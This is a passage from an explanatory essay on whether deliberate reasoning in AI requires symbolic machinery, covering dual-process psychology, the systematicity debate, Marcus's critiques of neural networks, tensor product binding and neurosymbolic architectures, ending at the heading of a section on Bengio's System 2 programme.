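# Intuition, Deliberation and Deep Learning: Does Reasoning Need Symbols?

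## Two kinds of thinking and two kinds of machine

Researchers have built artificial intelligence in two main ways. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections; "deep learning" means using networks with many layers of units. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete, structured expressions, as logic, algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Psychologists often divide human thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and since the late 1980s many writers have matched neural networks with intuition and symbolic systems with deliberation. This matching led to the claim, which AI researchers still dispute, that deep learning reproduces intuitive thinking but not deliberate reasoning. Some supporters of the claim add that deliberate reasoning needs symbolic methods such as logic, search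 or explicit programs.

### The bat and the ball

The stock example of the two kinds of thinking is the first puzzle in a three-question test from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but that is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. To find the right answer, let x be the ball's price in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

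Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. People had often crossed out 10 cents in the margins of their answer sheets and written 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the puzzle; those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. A version with less tidy numbers (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more) tripped up far fewer people, though the algebra is the same. Frederick gave the full test to 3,428 people, mostly American university students. A third of them got all three questions wrong and 17 percent got all three right.

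Some problems produce no intuition and can be solved only by slow thinking. Frederick's example is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. Someone who knows a method and is willing to use it will get 138.43.

Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 further studies of the bat and ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants, and found that people often keep the wrong answer after reflecting on it. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes in his summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was incorrect. Most people seem to reach that answer by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they often know they did. So for many people, this textbook case of unconscious, automatic thought is a small conscious calculation.

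The popular version of the distinction between two kinds of thinking comes from Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which borrowed the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. In a passage reprinted by the website Farnam Street, Kahneman writes that System 1 works quickly and automatically, with "no sense of voluntary control", while System 2 directs attention to effortful mental work such as complex computation. The labels have acquired a long list of contrasts: fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, biased and correct. If every item on the list were part of the definition, one conscious intuition would refute the theory.

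In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) kept very few of the listed features as defining. They treated the rest as typical correlates, which often accompany one kind of thinking but need not.

| | Intuitive (Type 1) | Deliberative (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Runs autonomously, without working memory | Requires working memory; simulates situations that are not real |
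| Typical only | Fast, parallel | Slow, one step at a time |
| Typical only | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Typical only | Associative | Rule-based |
| Typical only | Biased answers | Correct answers |
| Typical only | Unrelated to measured ability | Related to measured ability |

Deliberation has two defining features. It uses working memory, the small store in which a person keeps things in mind while using them, and it involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition apart from what one believes. To check the answer "10 cents", you have to suppose that it is true, work out that the total would then be $1.20, and not confuse the supposition with the facts of the puzzle. On this account, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation may or may not intervene. Evans and Stanovich stopped using "System 1" and "System 2" because the names wrongly suggest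 two systems in the brain, whereas intuition covers many different processes. Some psychologists reject the division even in this reduced form.

Deliberation is not defined as rule-based, a point that tends to get lost when the idea is applied to computing. A rule that someone has practised until it is automatic counts as intuitive, and Evans (2003), in *In two minds*, had already pointed out that the theory is neutral on whether people reason deductively with mental rules or by building mental models of a situation.

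### One small task, done by rules and by a network

The bat-and-ball puzzle can also test the two kinds of machine. Given the total price of two items and the difference between their prices, the machine must return the price of the cheaper one.

A symbolic program starts with two equations, ball + bat = total and bat = ball + difference. Using the rules of algebra, it replaces "bat" in the first equation with "ball + difference", gathers the terms and divides by two, which gives ball = (total − difference) / 2. The names in this expression are variables. Setting "total" to 1.10 and "difference" to 1.00 gives 0.05, and setting them to 0.37 and 0.13 gives 0.12, the correct price of the bagel. Attaching a value to a variable is called variable binding, and it lets a single rule cover every pair of prices, including pairs that no one has tried. But the programmer has to write the rules and find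 some way to turn a sentence about bats into equations.

A neural network, which has no equations to start from, is made of connected units that each carry a number. To compute its number, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Numbers enter at the input units and pass through one or more layers of "hidden" units to the output. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) describes the weights as doing the job that the program does in a conventional computer.

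The smallest network that can do the price task has two inputs, one output and two weights, with no non-linear function. If the weights start at 1 and −1, the output for the bat and ball is 1 × 1.10 − 1 × 1.00 = 0.10, the same mistake that people make. The correct answer is 0.05, so the error is also 0.05. Training shifts each weight by a small fraction of the error multiplied by that weight's input, in the direction that reduces the error. If the fraction is one tenth, the weights become 0.9945 and −1.005, and the output drops to about 0.089. After many such corrections the output reaches 0.05, with weights of about 0.975 and −1.023.

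This network answers one puzzle correctly but has learned almost nothing. Given the banana and the bagel, it returns about 23 cents instead of 12. After a few thousand rounds of training on both puzzles in turn, the weights settle at 0.5 and −0.5, the only pair that fits both. The network now computes half the total minus half the difference, the same formula that the algebra produced, so it gives the right answer for any prices. It never contained a symbol for the ball or a step of substitution.

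The toy succeeds so completely because it can only form a weighted sum of its inputs, and the formula is a weighted sum. This restriction is part of its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution a learning system's design favours before it sees any data. A large network is trained in broadly the same way, using an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error. But it has vastly more weights and a much looser bias, so many settings of the weights fit the training examples, and some of them behave like the "23 cents" network on anything new. One of the main disputes is whether such a network has systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly.

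Smolensky listed the complaints of people who had tried to build intelligence out of general rules, like the ones that work for every price. Their systems were brittle, and experts could not express much of their knowledge as rules, especially where common sense was involved. The approach had also revealed almost nothing about how the brain stores knowledge. Connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of this sort rather than by following stored rules, grew out of that disappointment.

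An older division among AI researchers, between "neats" and "scruffies", does not match the one between symbolic and neural systems. Roger Schank began to sort his colleagues this way in the 1970s. Neats wanted AI to rest on formal principles such as logic, while scruffies put together whatever worked. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, set the pairs side by side in the title of a 1991 article, "Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy". But Schank, a scruffy, wrote story-understanding programs that were entirely symbolic. Modern deep learning is scruffy in its reliance on trial and error, but one mathematical procedure, the repeated correction of weights, trains nearly all of its models.

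### Language models and their written steps

Most of the current debate is about large language models, which are neural networks whose basic training is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. To write a reply, such a model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text as its input.

This loop lets a model do something the two-weight network could not. The model can give the price of the ball straight away, or it can write out the equations first, with each line becoming input for the lines that follow. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further, by trial and reward, to write long chains of thought before answering. The steps come slowly and one after another, and earlier results remain available to later steps, which is at least reminiscent of working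 memory. How far the resemblance goes, and whether the answer actually depends on the written steps, are empirical questions.

### How the two pairs came together

Smolensky, who first made the comparison carefully, argued that much human knowledge takes the form of explicit instructions, as in physics textbooks, laws and the rules of an organisation, because other people must be able to check it and beginners must be able to follow it. A person who works through such instructions one by one acts as a "conscious rule interpreter", and an ordinary computer does the same job faster and without slips. Symbolic programs therefore made good models of novices solving physics problems.

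Smolensky assigned perception, practised movement, fluent speech and experts' hunches to a different mechanism, the "intuitive processor". Cognitive science had mostly assumed that this mechanism also follows rules, only unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that it is a network in which a concept such as "ball" is a pattern of activity spread over many units, so any description in terms of concepts and rules is at best approximate.

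The original proposal paired networks with intuition, but it did not leave deliberation to some other machine. A year earlier, in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), Smolensky had already taken up the problem of building the rule interpreter itself out of a network. In the 1988 article he concedes that it is "far from clear" whether networks have the power for high-level tasks. The reception was mixed. John McCarthy, a pioneer of logic-based AI, wrote in his 1987 notes *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* that it was worth exploring whether the symbolic level is insufficient by itself where intuition matters. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988) that thought has a structure which only symbols can supply.

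Psychology took over the pairing in a stronger form, making symbols part of the definition of slow thinking. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, started from the same dispute over whether the mind is a web of associations or a manipulator of symbols, and proposed that it is both. One system is associative and works by similarity and by what has occurred together in time. Sloman defines the other as rule-based, operating on symbolic structures with variables. Unlike Evans and Stanovich, Sloman had the two systems running side by side, so a person can feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once.

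That same year, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, objected that Sloman had treated several different distinctions as one. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had distinguished inferences that a network makes by settling into a state once from inferences that require it to settle several times in sequence, with different variable bindings. Sloman counted the first kind as associative and the second as rule-based. But the principle that "bank teller and feminist" cannot be more probable than "bank teller" alone is plainly a rule, and a person applies it in one step. The objection is sound, and it matters for the AI debate because "slow", "serial", "rule-based" and "symbolic" are four different properties, and a machine can have some without the others.

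The pairing still spread. Evans (2003) described typical System 1 processes as products of associative learning "of the kind produced by neural networks". After Kahneman's book made the two systems famous, AI researchers began to use them as labels for their own designs. "Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described a program for the board game Hex in which a neural network served as intuition and a search through possible moves served as deliberate planning. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a widely noticed lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", which treated deliberation as the next ability for networks to acquire.

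By 2026 some practitioners had reversed the labels. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text token by token and can reason through a chain of thought. The guide uses "System 1" for smaller neural networks that make a single decision, such as whether an email is spam, in 10 to 70 milliseconds, where a language model, also a neural network, typically takes between half a second and five seconds. Roitman distinguishes the two by speed and sequence, which Evans and Stanovich treat as only typical features, so calling a language model System 2 does not settle whether it can keep a supposition separate from a belief.

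### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that deep learning does System 1 but not System 2 combines answers to three questions, and people who reject it often reject different parts.

Whether human thinking comes in two kinds is a question for psychologists to settle. If it does not, applying the division to machines has no clear meaning either. If it does, the definition one picks determines what to test for, and tests for correct answers, step-by-step procedure and hypothetical thinking may lead to different verdicts on the same system.

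Whether neural networks lack the deliberative half is an empirical question, and the answer can change as networks change. It also depends on what counts as the network, which could be a single pass through the layers or a network that reads its own earlier output thousands of times.

A neural network's poor reasoning doesn't show that deliberation needs symbols, because the network might only need more training or a better design. The question of whether deliberation needs symbols also means different things depending on where the symbols are supposed to be, and there are three possible places.

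- They can sit outside the network, in tools. A language model can write a short program for the price of the ball, and an ordinary computer then runs it. It can also write a mathematical proof for a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules.
- They can be part of the design. An engineer may give a system separate slots for roles and values, or fix by hand a search procedure that calls on the network at each step. A system that joins a neural network to a symbolic one, in this way or through tools, is called neurosymbolic.
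- They can emerge through training. Nobody writes them in, but the finished network turns out to contain internal patterns that behave as symbols do, for instance one that marks whatever currently fills the role of "total".

Much disagreement comes from people not keeping these places separate. Two observers can agree that a model got the right price by writing and running a program, yet one sees proof that reasoning needs symbols and the other sees a neural network that has learned to program. A chain of thought is even harder to classify, because its discrete words and equations are outside the network, but the network wrote them.

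The answers to these questions combine into four main positions. The first holds that networks are good at intuition but lack deliberation, and that engineers should add symbolic machinery to supply it. The second agrees that networks have lacked deliberation but holds that they can learn it without hand-written rules, given suitable designs and training. The third holds that deliberation is a series of intuitive steps, each using the results of earlier ones, so a network running in a loop already has the basic mechanism. The fourth denies that there are two kinds of thinking, in which case deep learning would not be missing one of them.

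## The case for adding symbols to neural networks

People who want to add symbols to neural networks claim that deliberate thought needs symbolic structure. They also claim that training on examples will not reliably produce this structure, so engineers have to build it in or connect the network to something that already has it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic argument for the first claim in 1988. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the best-known argument for the second in 1998.

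### John loves the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that can conclude "A" from "A and B". The first is a network in which one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first switch on the second. The second machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P.

Both machines get from "A and B" to "A", but only the second would get from "C and D" to "C" without further work. Its rule relies on the fact that the written expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part. In the network, "A and B" is a label that helps people read the diagram, and the unit it labels has no parts. To make the network handle "C and D", an engineer must add two more units and another connection.

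The argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn build on this contrast has three premises.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain why. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A neural network either lacks this structure or has it. If it lacks it, it cannot explain why thought is systematic. If it has it, the network is only the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

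They conclude that the mind, at the level psychologists study, is a symbolic system, whatever its neurons are doing.

The first premise is hard to deny for ordinary sentences. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too, so that no creature could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the one in which the triangle is larger. They also extend the premise to reasoning and expect people to handle inferences of the same logical type about equally well. The evidence here is less favorable to them, because the bat-and-ball puzzle and its banana-and-bagel version have the same algebra, yet far fewer people get the second wrong. Fodor and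 Pylyshyn could reply that limits of memory and attention hide an underlying ability, which is how they explain why people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". That is reasonable, but the same allowance should be made for a network that fails on some combinations.

The second premise needs an extra assumption, because symbols make systematic thought easy to arrange but don't guarantee it. A grammar could list "John" among the words that may come before a verb but not among those that may come after it. A mind that used this entirely symbolic grammar could not think that the girl loves John. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised this kind of objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). Fodor and Pylyshyn get their result by assuming that "John" and "the girl" belong to one category whose members can fill either position.

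The third premise drew the most replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divides the two camps. One such scheme, Smolensky's tensor product (1990), represents each person and each role by a short list of numbers. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. In the example that Marcus (2003) gives in *Relations between Variables*, John is 1 1 0 and the role of agent (here, the one who loves) is 0 1 1. "John as agent" is a grid with rows 0 1 1, 0 1 1 and 0 0 0.

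To complete the thought, suppose the girl is 0 0 1 and the role of the loved one is 1 0 0. Binding these gives a second grid, and adding the two grids gives the rows 0 1 1, 0 1 1 and 1 0 0. To find out who loves, we multiply each row by the agent's list, number by number, and add up the products in each row. This gives 2 2 0, which is John's list doubled. Doing the same with the list for the loved one gives 0 0 1, the girl. The network holds only nine numbers, but John and the girl can each be recovered from them, and swapping the two produces the thought that the girl loves John.

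Fodor and Pylyshyn would call this a symbolic system running on a network. That may matter to psychologists, but engineers have no reason to mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic machine, and on their view the brain does so. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a network could acquire symbolic structure through training. If it could, nobody would need to add symbols by hand.

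Their other main argument, that a network cannot have an expandable memory because adding units changes its connections, has aged badly. They contrasted networks with a tape machine, which only needs more tape. A language model that rereads its own text can also use more memory without any change to its weights, up to the maximum length of text it can take in.

### A network that copies only even numbers

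*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) tested whether training could supply the missing structure, using the task of copying a binary number. People shown that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100 and 1110 with 1110 almost always guess that 1111 goes with 1111.

Marcus built a network with ten hidden units, plus one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a ten-digit binary number. After training on all 1,024 such numbers, it copied them correctly. Marcus then trained the same kind of network only on the even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

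The reason is the rule that corrected the price network's weights, which multiplies the error by the number arriving along the connection. The last input unit was 0 in every example, so the corrections to its weights were also 0 and they kept their random starting values. The last output unit should have given 0 in every example, so training adjusted its weights until it gave 0 whatever the other digits were. What the other nine output units had learned could not help, because the correction to an output unit's own weights does not depend on the other units' errors. The output units share a hidden layer, but each has to learn its own connections from it. The network therefore has to learn to copy each of the ten digits separately, and the correct answer for the tenth was 0 in every example. Marcus grants that always answering 0 for the tenth is a sound inference from the data, though not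 the one that people make.

More experience did not fix the problem. Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, even and odd, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still failed to reverse the digits of odd numbers. Another network learned to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but this network did not.

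Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then looked longer at a flashing light when it came with a sentence of a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than when it came with "wo fe wo", although all the syllables were new. This supports Marcus's claim that people freely extend rules to new cases. But seven-month-olds are not deliberating, so the result fits badly with the pairing of symbols with deliberation, and if Marcus is right, intuition needs symbols too.

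Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, turned these results into a list of what a mind must have.

- It must have operations over variables, such as "copy x", which work for every value of x, familiar or not.
- It must have structured representations, so that a phrase like "the boy on the corner" can fill a role just as "John" can.
- It must keep individuals distinct from kinds. Daffy is a duck, but what happens to Daffy does not happen to ducks in general.

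To meet the first requirement, a system needs to tell variables from their values, represent relations between variables, attach a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn such relations from examples. Marcus insists in the preface that he is criticizing only networks that have very little built-in structure and learn by backpropagation.

### Encoding and shared weights

The small price network described earlier learned a formula that worked for any prices, so it passed the test that Marcus's network failed. It succeeded because of its encoding, in which each price entered as one quantity on one unit. This encoding also works for copying. If the whole binary number enters as a single quantity and one weight connects the input to the output, a few examples bring the weight to 1, and the network then copies both odd and even numbers correctly.

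Another solution keeps the ten digits but makes all ten positions share one weight. During training on even numbers, the first nine digits push that weight towards 1. The tenth position uses the same weight, so it copies a 1 correctly the first time one appears there.

Marcus had considered both ideas and did not think either refuted his view. In his account, a single unit that can hold any number is a variable, and a weight of 1 is an instruction to copy it. A small network that moves along the digits and processes each one the same way is carrying out the program "copy each digit until none is left". On this view, such networks succeed because they implement symbol manipulation.

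A third idea was to represent each item as a set of features, so that a new item would be a new combination of old features. Marcus objects that new items often have new features, and that representing several items at once is ambiguous. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 Victoria, 1 and 3 Penny, and 2 and 4 Mike. To answer "Arthur and Victoria", a network switches on all four units, which is also how it would answer "Penny and Mike".

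The encoding reply is correct, and it limits what the 1998 experiment can prove, because the failure came from a particular design and most current designs are different. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the last digit has no weights of its own. Marcus is also right that people had to choose to share the weights and that training did not discover this. But weight sharing is a very general inductive bias, much less specific than a built-in logic engine. Yoshua Bengio, who debated Marcus in Montreal in 2019, thinks that such general biases may be enough. Experiments, such as those using the AI researcher François Chollet's puzzles, are needed to determine how far modern networks extend rules to new cases.

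### The practical case

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for symbols mainly on practical grounds, most of which do not depend on how capable networks become.

One of these grounds is that neural networks offer no guarantees. A network gives every possible output some probability, so it may still produce one that breaks a rule, which is serious where mistakes are dangerous. A symbolic component can exclude such outputs, but only if it determines the final output. One common method instead adds a penalty to the training error when the network breaks the rule. Belle and Marcus admit that a network trained this way may still break the rule, or may learn something other than what its designers intended. Even a solver that determines the final output guarantees only that its answer follows from the problem it was given. If a language model translates "the bat costs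 $1.00 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1.00", an equation solver will do the algebra correctly and still return the wrong price for the ball, 10 cents.

Networks also make poor use of expert knowledge. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs must never go together cannot write this rule into a network's weights, and there may be too few recorded cases to teach it by example. Language models have weakened this objection, since the pharmacist can put the rule in the model's instructions. But the model can still break the rule, which a symbolic program would enforce.

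Symbols can also make a system's answers easier to explain. A rule-based system can list the rules it applied, whereas nobody can tell from a network's weights why it gave a certain answer. In a combined system, however, the rules explain only the symbolic steps. If a network classifies a shadow on an X-ray as a tumour and a rule then recommends surgery, the rule explains the recommendation but not the diagnosis.

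Belle and Marcus's remaining worry is that networks, like almost all statistical models, do worse when the world differs from their training data. Retraining is expensive and does not always solve the problem. A rule such as the price formula does not have this limit. But few rules outside mathematics are like that, and a hand-written rule about road traffic can also fail in situations its author did not foresee.

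Advocates of adding symbols also point to studies in which language models did badly at planning and long procedures, including work by computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group. This is now the weakest part of their case, because those studies tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models are much more capable.

Belle and Marcus say a neurosymbolic approach is probably necessary for progress but "not sufficient on its own". They also say it is not a magic solution for trustworthiness, because formal methods can miss harms that nobody can quantify.

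Even "necessary" is a weaker claim than it looks, because Belle and Marcus count a language model that runs Python code as neurosymbolic. In a footnote, they set aside whether this counts in the same way as attaching a logic solver. Under this broad definition the claim is fairly safe, since ordinary chatbots already run code, but it gives engineers little reason to change the network itself. The same ambiguity affects both AlphaGeometry, the Google DeepMind geometry program that is their main success story, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

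### For and against neat design

Most of these practical arguments belong to the neat tradition. Formal principles are attractive because designers know in advance what kind of mistake the system can make. A logic program's conclusions follow from its premises, so if a conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, and a person can find and correct that premise without changing the others.

A symbolic program can also apply new knowledge immediately. If it is told that siblinghood is symmetric and that Dweezil is Moon's sibling, it will conclude that Moon is Dweezil's sibling. Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree network was trained on 100 of 104 facts about two families, and it got three of the four missing facts right in one run and all four in another. But it represented each person by a separate unit, so, as Marcus points out, what it had learned about siblings did not extend to anyone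 new.

The standard objection is that neat systems are brittle and depend on handwritten knowledge, which does not scale. Belle and Marcus largely agree when it comes to pure logic. John McCarthy hoped to write common sense as logical formulas, but in almost every application the list of relevant knowledge turned out to be incomplete, and few everyday statements are true without exception. Logic also handles pictures and sound badly. A black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels can be described with 256 propositions, one for each pixel, rather than the 2^256 that Belle and Marcus say are needed. But there are 2^256 possible images, and no expert could write rules that sort them all. Later researchers added probabilities to logic, which dealt with uncertainty but made the computations even heavier and left open where the probabilities would come from.

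Belle and Marcus answer that neural networks should handle data-heavy work such as perception. They add that people need not write every rule, because some systems, such as one from DeepMind in 2018, learn logical rules from noisy data. They also suggest using large hand-written collections such as CYC, which has recorded common sense in logical form since the 1980s, to check what language models produce.

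The objection is strong against neat design for a whole mind, and decades of experience support it. It is much weaker where people already know the rules exactly, as in algebra, chess or a programming language. A few lines of code state the rules of algebra completely, and more data would not improve them.

### Six ways to join the two

The term "neurosymbolic" covers very different designs. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types in a lecture, *The Third AI Summer* (2020), and many researchers still use his classification.

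| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in and come out, and a network does everything in between | A network that translates English text into French |
| 2 | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network for help | AlphaGo, whose search through possible moves uses a network to judge positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | DeepProbLog, in which a network reads handwritten digits and a logic program adds them |
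| 4 | A symbolic system produces the examples from which a network learns | A network that learned to integrate formulas from examples made with algebra software |
| 5 | Engineers turn logical rules into part of the network or its training | Logic Tensor Networks, which score how well a network's outputs satisfy a rule and train it to raise the score |
| 6 | A network calls on a symbolic reasoner while it works | ChatGPT sending a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo to the calculator Wolfram Alpha |

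Type 1 includes practically every language model, so people who doubt that networks need symbols can accept it. Type 4 is awkward for the claim that deliberation needs symbolic machinery, because the network uses the algebra software only during training and afterwards integrates formulas without it. Types 2, 3 and 6 keep a symbolic program running while the system works, and the program can reject a wrong answer only in these types. In type 5, the rule shapes what the network learns but usually cannot stop the network from breaking it later.

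### Deciding when to deliberate

A system with a fast part and a slow part must also decide when to use the slow one. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, including Francesca Rossi of IBM, proposed an answer based on Kahneman's account of human thought. Their architecture, SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), has fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason about the problem at hand, and a "metacognitive" module that chooses between them.

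In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), a fast solver always goes first and returns an answer with its confidence. The module accepts the answer after a quick check if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake. Otherwise it makes a more careful check, using each solver's past performance. It estimates how much better the slow solver's answer would be and what resources that solver would need, and it calls the slow solver only if the gain outweighs the resources. This resembles Evans and Stanovich's account of people, who answer by intuition unless they deliberate.

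Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, tested this with a simulated traveller moving between two cells on a 9 × 9 grid. The traveller lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken rule, such as entering a forbidden cell, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten went astray at random. The fast solver chose the move with the best past reward, weighted by its confidence. The module that decided whether to use the slow solver triggered a closer check if the system had made 200 or fewer decisions in that cell, if the current route was going clearly worse than usual, or if the confidence was 0.4 or lower. The check divided the slow solver's expected gain by its expected use of time and compared the result with a threshold. The threshold was zero in the reported runs, so the division made no difference.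 After a closer check, the slow solver ran whenever there was time and any gain was expected, except that the choice was random when there was almost no record of its performance.

Across ten grids with 1,000 journeys each, the combined system found routes about as good as the slow solver's, but much faster. The fast solver did badly on its own but improved inside the combined system, because it could learn from the slow solver's recorded moves. After about 450 journeys, the system used the fast solver more often than the slow one. Ganapini and colleagues compare this to the way reading becomes effortless with practice.

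They also report that the combined system's routes were more human-like than the fast solver's, but this result means little. They measured human-likeness against multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of choice that was also their slow solver, so a system that often used the slow solver would naturally score as more human-like.

More importantly, this slow solver does not use logic. It imitates a person whose attention shifts between the goal and the penalties while a preference for one move builds up. The psychologists who introduced the model in 2001 called it a "dynamic connectionist model". The grid experiment provides evidence for a good rule about when to deliberate, but not about whether deliberation needs symbols.

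The architecture can use a symbolic slow solver, and *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) applies the same two checks to planning problems, a traditional field of symbolic AI. But in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), the fast solver is a language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model, which is also a neural network. This system keeps everything that Booch and colleagues took from Kahneman, including the module that decides when to use the slow solver, but its slow solver is no longer symbolic.

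## The case for learning deliberation inside neural networks

Other researchers agreed that the neural networks of their day had intuition but little deliberation. They did not want to attach a symbolic program, and expected a better-designed network to learn deliberation from data. The best known of them are Bengio and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Both faced a problem that Smolensky had taken up in 1990. A network must be able to represent who did what to whom before it can reason about it.

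### Mary and John in four numbers

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with the tensor product, which binds John and the girl to their roles by multiplication because addition isn't enough.

Suppose a network represents Mary as the list (1, 2) and John as (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the lists of the people in it. "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" then both become (4, 3). If the network also adds a list for each role, such as (1, 0) for the lover and (1, 1) for the loved one, both sentences still come out the same, at (6, 4), because the sum does not depend on which person has which role.

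Multiplying each person's list by the role's list instead gives a grid of four numbers, and the network adds the two grids. (A slash separates the rows of a grid.)

| | Mary loves John | John loves Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Lover's grid | 1 0 / 2 0 | 3 0 / 1 0 |
| Loved one's grid | 3 3 / 1 1 | 1 1 / 2 2 |
| Sum | 4 3 / 3 1 | 4 1 / 3 2 |

The sums now differ. To recover the lover, the network multiplies each row of the sum by an "unbinding" list, number by number, and adds up the results. The list must give 1 when applied this way to the lover's role and 0 when applied to the loved one's role, as (1, −1) does. Applied to the rows of the first sum, it gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is Mary. Applied to the second, it gives 3 and 1, which is John. The unbinding list for the loved one is (0, 1), which reads off the right-hand column.

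Smolensky proved that unbinding lists exist and give exact recovery whenever no role's list is a weighted sum of the other roles' lists. A method that takes less computation uses the role's own list instead of the unbinding list. That works if the roles are at right angles to each other, but here they overlap, so using (1, 0) on the first sum returns (4, 3), an equal mixture of Mary and John.

Lists of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a third, such as the place, would make the answers less accurate. Larger networks hold more, and their accuracy falls gradually when they are overfilled. The network can also represent nested thoughts, such as "Bill thinks that Mary loves John", by binding the whole grid to another role. This turns four numbers into eight, and each extra level of nesting doubles the count again.

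Smolensky wanted most processing to weigh many soft constraints in parallel. He did not want the network to imitate a symbolic program step by step, because the result would be "just as brittle" as symbolic AI. But a network that could represent sentences could also retrieve rules stated in language and follow them one at a time. This would provide Smolensky's conscious rule interpreter without a separate symbolic machine.

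Fodor was still unconvinced years later. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (1997), Fodor objected that Mary is not really a part of the grid. In a written sentence, the word "Mary" is on the page and can have effects of its own, whereas none of the numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1 is Mary. That is a fair point about what explains systematic thought in people, but it matters much less to an engineer. Recovering Mary takes only a weighted sum, which every layer of a network computes anyway, so later layers can respond to Mary as the lover.

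Smolensky designed the binding by hand, which is the bigger gap for anyone who wants networks to learn deliberation. In simulations by Phillips and Halford, two widely used kinds of network generalised less well than human subjects, and networks with tensor products overcame the shortfall, but people had built in that structure too. Smolensky considered whether a network could find its own representation of sentences, as a child does, but replied that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough.

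### Bengio's System 2 programme

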